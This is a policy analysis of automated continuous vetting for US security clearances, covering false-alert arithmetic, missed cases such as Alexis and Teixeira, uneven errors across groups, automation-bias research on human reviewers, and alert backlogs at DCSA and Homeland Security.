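The same arithmetic applies to every kind of check. Suppose continuous vetting covers 4 million people and 0.1 percent of them have a serious problem. The software flags 90 percent of that group and only 1 percent of everyone else. The population figure is close to DCSA's own total, but the other numbers are invented.

1. The number of people with a serious problem is 0.1 percent of 4 million, or 4,000.
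2. The software flags 90 percent of them, which gives 3,600 true alerts and leaves 400 people unnoticed.
3. The other 3,996,000 people have no serious problem. The software flags 1 percent of them, which gives 39,960 false alerts.
4. The total is 43,560 alerts, of which 3,600 are true. That is about 8 percent.

The software raises no alert for 99 percent of harmless workers, yet eleven out of twelve of its alerts are false. Harmless workers outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so the 1 percent of them flagged by mistake outnumber the workers flagged correctly. Statisticians call the proportion of workers who are not harmless, here 0.1 percent, the base rate. People who judge an alert by the software's accuracy alone tend to overlook it.

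A "false" alert here is one about a person who has no serious problem. Most of the 39,960 alerts might rest on accurate records of minor matters, so the calculation does not imply that 92 percent of the records are wrong. The 92 percent figure is similar to Homeland Security's share of low-risk alerts by coincidence.

How often alerts are wrong depends strongly on the base rate, the share of workers who have a serious problem. If that share were 3 percent, as in the Army pilot, about 74 percent of alerts would be true. If it were 0.01 percent, fewer than 1 percent of alerts would be true. The same software could therefore look excellent in a pilot with many problem cases and poor once agencies extend it to a lower-risk workforce.

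In the main example, an alert raises the chance that a worker has a serious problem from one in 1,000 to about one in twelve. That is still a good reason to look further, but not to suspend workers on the alert alone, since about eleven of every twelve suspended would have done nothing serious.

### How a second check changes the result

Now suppose an analyst reviews all 43,560 alerts and keeps 90 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. If the analyst's mistakes are independent of the software's, 3,240 true alerts and 3,996 false ones remain, and the share of alerts that are true rises from 8 to 45 percent.

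The calculation is simpler with odds. Before any check, the odds that a worker has a serious problem are 1 to 999. The software is 90 times as likely to flag someone with a problem as someone without one, so an alert multiplies the odds by 90, to about 1 to 11. The analyst is nine times as likely to keep a true alert as a false one, so if the analyst keeps the alert, the odds are multiplied by nine, to about 0.8 to 1.

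The improvement depends on whether the analyst checks independent evidence, such as the court file or documents from the worker. An analyst who reads only the database entry that triggered the alert will often repeat its mistake. Suppose half of the false alerts contain an error the analyst cannot see, so they all pass review. The analyst removes 90 percent of the rest, as before.

| Review | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share true | Serious cases missed in total |
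|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 3,600 | 39,960 | 8% | 400 |
| Independent second check | 3,240 | 3,996 | 45% | 760 |
| Second check that shares half the errors | 3,240 | 21,978 | 13% | 760 |

The shared errors cancel most of the benefit. The reviewer is equally careful in the second and third rows, and only the available evidence differs. A supervisor who approves the analyst's notes without looking at the underlying records may add little accuracy.

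As the last column shows, the analyst wrongly closes 360 true alerts, which nearly doubles the number of serious cases that nobody acts on. Adding a third reviewer who could also close alerts would further reduce the false alerts but miss even more of the true ones. Reviewing alerts also cannot find the 400 people whom the software never flagged.

### When the record is incomplete

In 2004, Seattle police arrested Aaron Alexis for shooting out the tires of a construction worker's car. When he joined the Navy three years later, background investigators relied on court records and did not obtain the police report, according to a staff report that the House Oversight Committee published in February 2014. The summary that the Navy's adjudicator received before Alexis held a clearance said he had deflated the tires and did not mention a gun.

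The investigators had found the right person and the right arrest, but their source omitted the most important fact. An automated system searching the same court records would have returned the same incomplete account, so faster checks would not have corrected the omission.

Continuous vetting would have had a better chance of catching Alexis's 2010 arrest. Police in Fort Worth, Texas, arrested him after he fired a bullet through the ceiling of his apartment. Under today's rules the arrest would probably have produced an alert, but it is less clear that he would have lost his clearance. Alexis said that the gun had gone off while he was cleaning it, and prosecutors did not charge him. An adjudicator who still believed that the earlier Seattle incident involved deflated tires might well have accepted that explanation, but the full Seattle report would have shown that this was his second shooting.

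The clearest warning came about six weeks before the attack. In August 2013 Alexis told police in Newport, Rhode Island, that people were following him and using a microwave machine to send vibrations into his body. The police did not arrest him, but they reported the encounter to security staff at the local naval station. His employer was also worried and briefly took him off the job, then sent him back without telling the Navy what it knew. The seven categories of data that the systems now search would not normally include a police encounter like this one.

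After two reviews of the shooting, the Department of Defense told a task force to start a series of pilot projects using ACES (Department of Defense, 2014). The reviews also led to proposals that had little to do with databases. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel said at a briefing that the department would consider better screening of recruits, further steps to remove the stigma of treatment, and ways to ensure the quality of mental health care (Department of Defense, 2014). These measures address what happened in Alexis's last months better than a criminal record check does, because they make it more likely that someone who is ill will get help or that a colleague will speak up.

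### When colleagues notice and the databases do not

Jack Teixeira's leak is a stronger example of a problem that record checks could not reveal. The Air National Guard had given him a top secret clearance for a job maintaining computer systems, and he used it to read intelligence reports unrelated to his work.

According to court filings, a colleague saw Teixeira take notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and put them in his pocket. The next month, superiors learned that he might be ignoring an instruction to stop taking notes, and they told him to end his "deep dives" into intelligence. In January 2023, another member of the unit saw him looking at unrelated intelligence again. The FBI arrested him in April.

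In a report published that December, the Air Force's inspector general found that three people in Teixeira's chain of supervision knew of as many as four incidents and did not fully report them to security officials. Some feared that the officials would overreact. The Air Force disciplined fifteen people.

A written report from any of these supervisors could have entered the vetting system, which is designed to accept information from agencies and outside databases. Software that monitored the technician's computer use might also have flagged that he kept opening intelligence reports. But there was nothing for an arrest or credit check to find. A commander who assumed that continuous vetting covered everyone might have felt less need to report what the unit had seen, although there is no evidence that anyone in this case reasoned that way.

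### When there is no record

Some serious conduct, like Snowden's, leaves no trace in any database until it is too late, and starting to spy may even make a person less likely to meet the thresholds for an alert. Aldrich Ames, a Central Intelligence Agency officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, when he was short of money. Moscow's payments ended his money problems, and in 1989 he bought a $540,000 house in cash. A rule about unpaid debts would have been more likely to flag Ames before he became a spy than at any time in the nine years he spied. A check for suspicious transactions would have been more likely to flag him during those years, because he made large cash deposits, but he split some of them into smaller amounts to avoid attention.

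High thresholds, missing fingerprints and outdated names cause other misses. No agency has published an estimate of how many serious problems its checks miss, and the 90 percent detection rate in the worked example is an assumption. Analysts discover many false alerts by investigating them, but a missed case usually comes to light only if the person is caught in some other way. Successes such as the 2021 attempted-murder warrant are therefore weak evidence about the detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases produced no alert.

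### Do errors fall unevenly?

The council's alert charts do not break down alerts by race, sex, age or national origin, or give error rates for any group, so there is no direct public evidence on whether continuous vetting makes more mistakes about some workers than others. Evidence about names, arrests and credit gives good reason to expect that it does.

Mistaken matches are more likely when many people share a name. In November 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned companies that matching records by name alone was likely to cause more errors for Hispanic, Black and Asian people, because surnames in those groups are less varied than among white Americans. In the 2000 census, 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population. Vetting software uses more than a name, which should shrink the difference in errors, but many court records contain little other identifying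 information.

The risk of a false match also depends on how a person is checked. A contractor named Maria Garcia who is not yet enrolled in Rap Back probably runs a higher risk of being matched to a stranger's arrest record than a government employee with the same name whose fingerprints are enrolled.

Arrest rates also differ by race. Using a national survey of young people, Robert Brame and colleagues estimated in 2014 that 49 percent of Black men and 38 percent of white men had been arrested by age 23, excluding minor traffic offenses. Even if every arrest record were equally likely to lack an outcome, Black men would have more incomplete records per person than white men. Cleared workers have already passed an investigation, so the gap among them may be smaller than in the whole population.

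The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in 2021 that people in mostly Black neighborhoods were more than twice as likely as people in mostly white ones to have disputes on their credit reports for nearly every type of loan. A dispute does not prove an error, and people in some neighborhoods may be more likely to dispute the errors they find, but the pattern is consistent with errors being more common in some neighborhoods than in others.

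One group can receive more alerts than another even if the system is equally accurate for both. If one group has more overdue debt, for example, an accurate system will flag its members more often. Whether the software applied the debt rule correctly is a separate question from whether the rule is a fair test of trustworthiness. Measuring unequal error requires knowing how many of each group's alerts were false and why.

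Suppose two groups of 10,000 workers each include 10 serious cases, and the software finds nine of them in each group. It wrongly flags 1 percent of the other workers in the first group and 2 percent in the second, where common surnames cause more mistaken matches. About 8 percent of alerts are true in the first group, but only about 4 percent are in the second. An analyst who trusts every alert equally will be wrong about twice as many people in the second group, without meaning to treat anyone differently.

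## Do reviewers defer to the flag?

No published study measures whether the people who review continuous vetting alerts accept them too readily. Researchers have measured how often clearance adjudicators agree with one another, and one test compared their decisions with those of rule-based software. But nobody appears to have given reviewers alerts known to be wrong and counted how many they caught. Any conclusion about deference therefore has to be inferred from this research and from experiments on other people, including military cadets, civil servants and members of the public. The evidence suggests that adjudicators are unlikely to defer to every alert when they make final clearance decisions. It is less clear about the earlier steps, where an analyst decides whether a record belongs to a worker and whether it needs attention.

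### Two errors of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two errors that result from this bias: acting on wrong output (commission) and failing to act because the system raised no alert (omission).

In the hypothetical case of Thomas Walker, an analyst who reported the Ohio arrest as Walker's without asking for the court file would have made an error of commission.

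Errors of omission are easier to overlook. Suppose a security officer hears that a worker has been borrowing money from colleagues. The officer checks the database, finds no alert and drops the matter, although the worker's overdue debts are just below the alert threshold. It can also happen within a file, when an analyst resolves a debt alert but misses an unreported foreign trip recorded a few pages later.

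Attention explains much of this deference. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they found that people are most likely to skip an independent check when they already have a lot to think about, so a heavy workload should make deference worse.

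Reliable systems can also encourage reviewers to defer. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review finding that people wrongly deferred more often to consistently accurate automation than to automation whose accuracy varied. In vetting, the fingerprint match is the most likely to have this effect. It nearly always identifies the arrested person correctly, so analysts have good reason to trust it and little practice in doubting it. They may then extend that trust to the rest of the record, including a charge that a clerk entered wrongly.

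### When most alarms are false

People may also start to dismiss real alarms when a system raises many false ones. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Bedside monitors sound so often for harmless reasons that nurses can become slow to respond.

The conditions of continuous vetting can encourage analysts to dismiss alerts out of habit. In the earlier worked example, 3,600 of 43,560 alerts concerned a worker with a serious problem. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right about 92 percent of the time but would miss all 3,600 serious cases. Experience would do little to correct the habit. If serious cases arrive at random, an analyst has nearly one chance in five of handling 20 alerts in a row without seeing one, and a wrongly closed alert produces no immediate sign of the error.

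In a related problem, which researchers call "algorithm aversion," people reject sound advice from software in favor of their own judgment. This can happen without fatigue. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that reading.

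The same analyst can trust some alerts too much and dismiss others too quickly, especially if software also ranks them. Suppose an analyst closed low-rated alerts after a glance and forwarded high-rated ones without much checking. The first would look like alarm fatigue and the second like automation bias, but in both cases the analyst would be deferring to the software's ranking. No agency has published evidence on whether its analysts do either.

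### What studies of adjudicators have measured

The PERSEREC test of eVetting comes closest to showing how people treat cases that software did not approve. Adjudicators had approved all but one of the secret-clearance applicants whom the rules would have referred to a person. In the low-risk job sample, Baweja and colleagues found that adjudicators had approved 2,254 of the 2,266 cases that failed the rules. Adjudicators could not have approved so many of these cases if they treated every referral as a reason to refuse.

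The test is still weak evidence about alerts. A referral, which even a wrong graduation month could cause, is a much milder signal than a new arrest. The researchers did not examine whether a software result had influenced the adjudicators' decisions. They also left out 246 low-risk cases that the department's central office had transferred to the employing organization. The office does this when it cannot readily approve a person, so some of the hardest cases may be missing. All of the people in the test were new applicants, whereas an alert concerns someone the government has already decided to trust.

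Investigators' warnings did not determine the outcome either. Investigators had rated about two thirds of the secret-clearance cases as something other than "no issues", yet adjudicators approved all, or all but one, of those cases.

An older PERSEREC study, *Adjudicative Guidelines and Investigative Standards in the Department of Defense* (Carney and Marshall-Mies, 2000), tested whether adjudicators agree with one another. Fourteen senior adjudicators and an administrative judge, who averaged 12 years of experience, reviewed 13 real but anonymized cases. The researchers chose difficult cases to make disagreement as likely as possible. Each participant worked alone and recommended granting or denying eligibility. On average, 81 percent sided with the majority.

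That figure makes agreement sound higher than it was. With only two possible answers, the majority always includes at least half the group, and if 15 people tossed coins, the majority would average about 60 percent. A better measure is how often two randomly chosen reviewers would agree, which the case-by-case results imply is about three times in four.

Agreement was also lower on the kinds of problem that record checks are good at finding. All participants agreed about the computer misuse case, but 79 percent took the majority view in the main criminal case and 67 percent did in the financial case, while the alcohol case split the group evenly. Three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show that experienced adjudicators can disagree about how to judge a debt or an arrest.

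The department had made official decisions in nine of the 13 cases, and on average 62 percent of participants agreed with them. Most of the disagreement came from two cases, one about foreign preference and the other about mental health and sexual behavior. The department had granted eligibility in both, but more than 85 percent of participants would have denied it in each. After discussing the cases with the lowest agreement, Carney and Marshall-Mies concluded that the facts, such as conflicting statements, caused more of the difficulty than the guidelines did.

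Consistency is a separate matter from deference. If all 15 participants had trusted the same mistaken police record, they would have agreed and all been wrong. DHRA, the Defense Department's human resources agency, claims that automated adjudication made clearance decisions more consistent, but that doesn't show the decisions were more accurate. Software that applies a fixed rule gives identical files identical answers, whether or not the rule is a good one. The department did have a consistency problem. GAO's *DOD Personnel* (2001), an audit of how adjudicators documented adverse information in top secret cases, called for more consistency.

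RAND's *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* lists confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports what one already believes, among the factors that could distort decisions. RAND's *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* reports that vetting staff receive training on cognitive biases. Neither study measured how staff respond to an automated alert or whether the training changes what they do.

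### How a label can color later judgments

The best recent experiment with vetting staff comes from Sweden. Malmgren and Dahl (2025), in *Judgements about loyalty*, recruited 58 people who conduct security vetting interviews in the defense industry. Each read five applicants' files of about eight pages. The files differed only in the applicant's name and gender and, in four of them, a tie to Britain, Germany, Brazil or Thailand through birth, parents or marriage.

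After each file, the interviewers said whether it contained information that might be relevant to the security assessment, then rated the applicant's loyalty on a seven-point scale. They said yes to the first question 48 percent of the time, and they differed widely over which foreign ties counted. The expected loyalty rating was 0.77 points lower when an interviewer had said yes.

Swedish guidance treats a foreign tie as something to examine, not as evidence of disloyalty, but the interviewers seem to have slid into treating it as evidence. Malmgren and Dahl suggest that the judgment of relevance may anchor later judgments. American vetting has similar labels. Once an analyst marks an alert "valid", a later reader may take the word to mean that the concern itself is justified.

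The experiment cannot prove that the label caused the lower ratings. The interviewers chose the label themselves, so an interviewer who already distrusted an applicant might have both marked the file and lowered the rating because of that distrust. The experiment also involved no software, and most of the participants were recruiters who handle vetting as one part of their job. DCSA's full-time adjudicators may behave differently.

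### Experiments with officials and national security tasks

Experiments published before 2025 had mixed results. Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In samples of 605 and 904 citizens, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

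The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Citizens followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of the prediction's source. The researchers called this "selective adherence". It did not appear in their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, who showed no general automation bias either. The Dutch government had recently faced a scandal in which officials relying on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused people of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers thought the scandal might have made civil servants more alert to the danger.

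Selective adherence would be a serious problem in clearance work because it could be missed when the overall rate of deference is low. A reviewer might question most alerts but too quickly accept one about a worker with a foreign-sounding name. *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers, found a similar pattern with a mock predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed its recommendations when they matched the officers' professional intuition. Adding an explanation did not affect their trust.

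*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a much larger experiment with a task closer to national security. The researchers surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants each judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

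People changed their answers 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. People who had done well in the practice rounds also switched less often.

These percentages measure reliance, which is not always a mistake, since about half the advice should have been correct. The participants also got only 53 percent of the practice aircraft right, little better than guessing, so many had no sound judgment of their own to rely on. A vetting analyst comparing two addresses is better able to judge independently.

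For a 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with people who had relevant training, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. The table below covers the easier rounds in which AI advice contradicted the person's first answer.

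| Result, as a share of those rounds | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected correct advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first row understates how often people followed wrong advice, because the total includes rounds in which the advice was right. In a model limited to rounds with wrong AI advice, the estimated chance of following it was about 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for the cadets. The cadets had also done better in practice, identifying 77 percent of the aircraft correctly compared with the public's 52 percent, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI.

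Both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Some of this may reflect confidence in a first answer, which the researchers could not separate from distrust of the software. The cadets were better than the other group at resisting bad advice but no better at accepting good advice, so training that reduces one problem may not reduce the other.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was human or artificial. People can only adjust their trust in this way if they know how reliable their tools are. It is not known whether DCSA's analysts see a validation rate for their alerts.

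### What newer research changes

More recent reviews suggest that whether people defer to machines depends more on expertise and effort than on any universal tendency to obey them. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of the bias was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks that resembled their real work, including all four that found no bias.

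This is reassuring about adjudicators, except that, according to the survey, people are more prone to automation bias when they make predictions, because predictions are harder. Validators mostly check facts, but adjudicators have to predict whether a debt or a drinking problem will return. A risk score or an AI summary could therefore influence adjudication more than today's rule-based alerts do.

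The effort needed to correct an alert also affects whether reviewers defer to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on advanced AI, describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favorable view of AI. An analyst who suspects that an arrest record belongs to someone else may have to request a court file and wait for it, while passing the alert on takes a few minutes. For a trivial alert, closing it may be quickest. Effort can therefore lead the same analyst to accept some alerts and dismiss others.

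The report also finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength varies with the task, the design of the software and how accountable people are. The kind of AI that DCSA wants for its reviewers may add another risk. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that language models present their advice with fluent explanations, which can make it seem more credible. A reviewer sees fewer signs of trouble in a polished summary of a court record than in a database entry with half its fields empty.

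None of these experiments tested vetting staff with a current AI system. Even the West Point cadets saw only advice that the researchers had labeled as coming from AI.

The aircraft experiments also differ from vetting in that participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so they had to change their minds to defer. An analyst sees the alert first and may never form an independent view, which probably makes deference more likely in vetting than the experiments suggest. But the participants had only seconds to decide and nothing else to consult, whereas an analyst can look for more evidence.

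### What a reviewer stands to lose

Incentives could lead even an unbiased reviewer to defer to the flag. If an analyst closes an alert and the worker later commits a serious crime or leaks secrets, investigators will look for whoever closed it, and the case may reach Congress and the newspapers. If an analyst wrongly upholds an alert, the worker may lose months of pay or a career, but the harm is usually private. The rule that doubt counts against the worker also makes an overcautious decision easy to defend.

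A little arithmetic shows how strong this pressure could be. Let *p* be the chance that an alert reflects a serious problem, *M* the cost to the reviewer of missing one, and *W* the cost to the reviewer of wrongly upholding an alert. A reviewer who thinks only of those costs will uphold the alert when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If missing a serious alert would be 20 times as bad for the reviewer as wrongly upholding one, the reviewer has reason to uphold any alert with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being serious, or about 5 percent. In the earlier worked example, an unchecked alert had about an 8 percent chance of being serious, so this reviewer would uphold every alert unread. If a miss were only five times as bad, the threshold would rise to about 17 percent, and the reviewer would need more evidence before upholding anything. These ratios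 are invented, but they show that telling reviewers about automation bias will not help much if closing an alert still feels dangerous.

The same incentives do little to prevent errors of omission. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. A reviewer who closes an alert can be blamed because their name is attached to it, but if the software never raised an alert, nobody made a decision they could be blamed for.

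Other incentives favor the worker. Revoking a clearance takes more work than keeping it, and employers want their staff back. These pressures fall mainly on adjudicators, while an analyst can forward a doubtful alert at little personal risk. This combination would likely lead analysts to forward too many alerts and adjudicators to resolve most of them in the worker's favor. Most validated cases in the Defense Department's pilot did end favorably, but careful checking at both stages would explain that result equally well.

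### Why adjudicators may resist the flag

There is good reason to think adjudicators do not simply follow alerts. DCSA describes them as trained staff who apply a standard set of guidelines to each person's circumstances. The mitigating conditions require an adjudicator reviewing a debt alert to consider illness, job loss and repayment, none of which appear in the alert. A statement of reasons that cited only the alert would also be hard to defend.

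Outcomes support this view up to a point. Carney and Marshall-Mies report that the Defense Department took more than 400,000 actions on eligibility a year in the late 1990s. In 1998 it made 3,129 denials and revocations, fewer than one for every hundred actions. Another 14,703 cases with disqualifying information, nearly five times as many, ended without a decision because the person had left the department's authority. The low rate of denials and revocations therefore understates how often disqualifying information coincided with the end of a cleared job, though some of these people may have left for unrelated reasons and others because they expected an unfavorable decision.

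The protection also depends on what information reaches the adjudicator. One senior adjudicator in the PERSEREC study called the whole-person concept "more myth than reality". Others disagreed, and a member of an appeal board praised how discussion from different viewpoints led to a judgment of the whole person. Carney and Marshall-Mies explain the skepticism by noting that investigations concentrate on disqualifying facts and possible mitigation, and rarely describe the rest of someone's life. Only about half of the officials they surveyed thought the investigative standards supplied the necessary information to a great extent. An adjudicator can weigh a file conscientiously and still give an alert too much influence because most of the file is about the alert.

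These safeguards are weaker at validation. The analyst has no list of mitigating conditions to consult. Analysts must write a statement of reasons only when they propose a refusal, so a tired analyst can close an alert that deserved attention without writing one.

### Why agreement rates cannot settle the question

An agency could easily calculate how often its reviewers uphold alerts, but neither a high rate nor a low one would show whether they defer to the alerts or judge independently. The table shows five invented reviewers, each with 1,000 alerts. "Sound" alerts are those that deserve action.

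| Reviewer | Sound alerts | Upheld | Wrongly upheld | Wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 900 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Checks carefully | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Skims and guesses | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Accepts every "high-risk" rating | 80 | 150 | 90 | 20 |

The first reviewer upholds 90 percent of alerts because 90 percent are sound. The skimmer and the careful reviewer in the third row both uphold 8 percent, yet the skimmer misses three quarters of the serious cases. The last reviewer closes 85 percent of alerts, which looks independent, but never questions the software's ranking.

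The real figures are ambiguous in the same way. The favorable decisions in the pilot could mean that adjudicators corrected an oversensitive system, or that they let some real problems pass. A rise in the share of alerts upheld could mean that reviewers had become more deferential, or that someone had improved the thresholds.

Researchers could measure deference by using alerts already known from independent evidence to be right or wrong. They could also give comparable reviewers the same file and show the alert to only half of them. If those who saw it judged the worker more harshly, the difference would show how much the alert had influenced them.

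## Can reviewers keep up with the alerts?

DCSA could not keep up with its alerts in the spring of 2026, when the number awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in three months, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). There are no public figures on how many analysts review alerts or how long they spend on each one, so outsiders have to judge the strain on them from queues and waiting times.

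### DCSA's queue of follow-up cases

These are alerts that raise an issue an investigator has to resolve, perhaps by getting court papers or interviewing the worker. A rise of 18,000 in one quarter means that about 200 more cases arrived each day than investigators finished. To clear the 27,000 within a year, DCSA would have to finish about 6,750 more cases each quarter than it receives.

The council blames an "influx" of alerts but does not say what caused it. Agencies enrolled many public trust workers that quarter, which may be part of the cause, because a worker's first search turns up old records. Some cases may also be left over from an earlier surge. Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, measured the bars in the council's unlabeled alert chart and estimated that previously unreported alerts peaked near 125,000 in July–September 2025, then fell to about 53,000 in January–March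 2026.

Continuous vetting was supposed to free investigators from routine reinvestigations. But in June 2026, the number of follow-up cases waiting was three and a half times the number of reinvestigations that agencies scheduled in the first quarter of 2025. A follow-up case should usually take less work than a full reinvestigation, so investigators may still have less work overall than before.

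### Two totals for the same quarter

Follow-up cases and applicants' background checks compete for the same investigators. The council publishes the size of DCSA's whole investigations queue in a main report and a supplement, which give different figures for April–June 2026.

| Quarter | Main report | Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | 101,000 | About 100,700 |
| April–June 2026 | 121,000 | Over 152,000 |

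The main report may have a lower total because it leaves out follow-up cases, but the evidence is mixed. Subtracting the 27,000 follow-up cases from the supplement's total of 152,000 gives 125,000, which is close to the main report's 121,000. But the two totals agreed at the start of the quarter, when about 9,000 follow-up cases were already waiting. The explanation therefore works only if the Performance Accountability Council started adding these cases to the supplement during the quarter, and it mentions no such change. The council also cites follow-up on alerts as a reason for the rise in the lower total. A footnote in the supplement limits its count to "initial case types", which should exclude follow-up cases altogether.

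The Performance Accountability Council's totals have differed before. Its *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026) put the queue at about 117,000 at the end of 2025, while its later chart gives 109,000 for that quarter. The safest estimate for June 2026 is therefore a range of 121,000 to 152,000. Even the lower figure is far above the council's target of about 80,000 by the end of September, set out in its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026).

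If the higher total is right, the queue grew by about 51,000 cases during the quarter, and 18,000 of them, roughly a third, came from follow-up on alerts. The council also cites military requests, seasonal hiring and the upgrading of positions as causes of the increase.

The average investigation time for all initial high-risk cases fell from 108 days to 82, even as the queue grew. That average covers only finished cases, so it does not yet include those still in the queue. The council warns that the larger queue could slow investigations in the coming quarters.

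### Homeland Security's half a million alerts

The Department of Homeland Security has reported the largest alert count of any agency. The figure emerged at the September 2, 2026 meeting of the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee. According to Jamison, who drew on a Federal News Network story, the department handled more than 500,000 alerts in the previous quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. It rated 92 percent of alerts low-risk, 6 percent medium-risk and 2 percent high-risk, which would mean about 460,000, 30,000 and 10,000 alerts respectively.

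At that pace, about 5,500 alerts arrive each day, and if each stays open for 13 days, roughly 71,000 are open at any time. The alerts that matter most could also wait much longer than the 13-day average. If low-risk alerts took 10 days, the other 8 percent would have to average more than 47 days for the overall average to be 13.

The department's own slides from the committee's March meeting, which NISPPAC (2026) published with the minutes, give very different numbers.

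| | March 2026 slides | September 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | About 15,000 (period not stated) | More than 500,000 in a quarter |
| Average time | 15 to 71 days, depending on the part of the department | 13 days |
| Share rated low-risk | Apparently 93% | 92% |

The slides list 336,792 people enrolled. Unless enrollment has since grown much larger, 500,000 alerts in three months would be about 1.5 per person, which is hard to believe if each alert is a new concern. The September figure may count every record the databases returned, including duplicates and matters the department already knew about. That would fit the shorter average time, since staff or software can dismiss a duplicate quickly. The reported figure could also be wrong.

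DCSA reports fewer alerts than Homeland Security for a population more than ten times as large. Jones cites a council figure of 1.13 new "actionable" alerts per 100 enrolled people in October–December 2025. If the March slides cover one quarter, Homeland Security's rate was about 4.5 per 100, and the rate based on the September figure was roughly 150. Differences between the two workforces could explain a fourfold difference in rates, but hardly a 130-fold one. The agencies are almost certainly counting different things, so we cannot tell from their totals which has the heavier workload.

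### The people who wait

The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA takes up to about two days to approve a cleared worker's transfer to a new post within the Defense Department. Contractors say an unresolved alert can delay the move for much longer. LaToya Coleman, who raised the problem at the September meeting, asked DCSA to tell companies how long alerts normally take to resolve. DCSA has not published that figure or the number of workers affected. Tom Giancoli, the DCSA branch chief, said the agency was collecting more information on how it manages and resolves alerts.

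Contractors had earlier made a similar complaint to GAO, saying that agencies gave them no updates when clearance transfers stalled. If a company isn't told that an alert will take three months to resolve, it may leave the post empty instead of assigning someone else.

Some delays begin because DCSA cannot reach the person. The alert then stays open while the worker, who may not know about it, sends no explanation. DCSA's new online platform could ease or worsen this problem by letting workers report incidents directly, a feature the Performance Accountability Council scheduled for September 2026. In a question submitted to the March meeting, Douglas Cameron objected that the platform leaves out facility security officers, who help employees write complete reports and include mitigating facts. According to NISPPAC, DCSA had not answered him when the committee published the minutes in June.

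After an investigation ends, the case still has to wait for an adjudicator. DCSA's slides show that between the end of fiscal 2025 and February 21, 2026, the number of contractor cases under investigation fell from about 24,000 to 13,500, while the number awaiting adjudication doubled from about 6,000 to 12,000. These totals include applicants as well as people who already hold clearances.

The most serious alerts can take the longest to resolve. The Department of Energy now orders a full reinvestigation only when it cannot resolve an alert or an issue a worker has reported. In the slowest month of 2025, the fastest 90 percent of its reinvestigations of contractors with top secret clearances averaged 387 days. Some of those cases may have been routine reinvestigations begun under the old system.

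Delay can also leave a real risk in place. Homeland Security's inspector general found that dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). Department officials denied that the employees had held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting. The dispute concerns security vetting in general, so it is weak evidence about automated alerts.

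### How many analysts would it take?

Suppose an analyst has 450 hours in a quarter to review alerts. Thirteen 40-hour weeks come to 520 hours, and leave, training and meetings take up the other 70. The number of analysts needed is the number of alerts in the quarter multiplied by the hours each one takes, divided by 450. The table uses 500,000 alerts.

| Average time per alert | Total hours | Analysts needed |
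|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 50,000 | 111 |
| 30 minutes | 250,000 | 556 |
| 2 hours | 1,000,000 | 2,222 |

A sensible agency would spend more time on serious alerts. If low-risk alerts took 6 minutes to review, medium-risk ones an hour and high-risk ones four hours, the department would need about 258 analysts. The high-risk alerts, only 2 percent of the total, would take up a third of the analysts' time.

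The number of analysts needed depends heavily on which alert count is right. At 30 minutes each, reviewing the 15,000 alerts in the March slides would take 17 analysts, while the September count would take 556.

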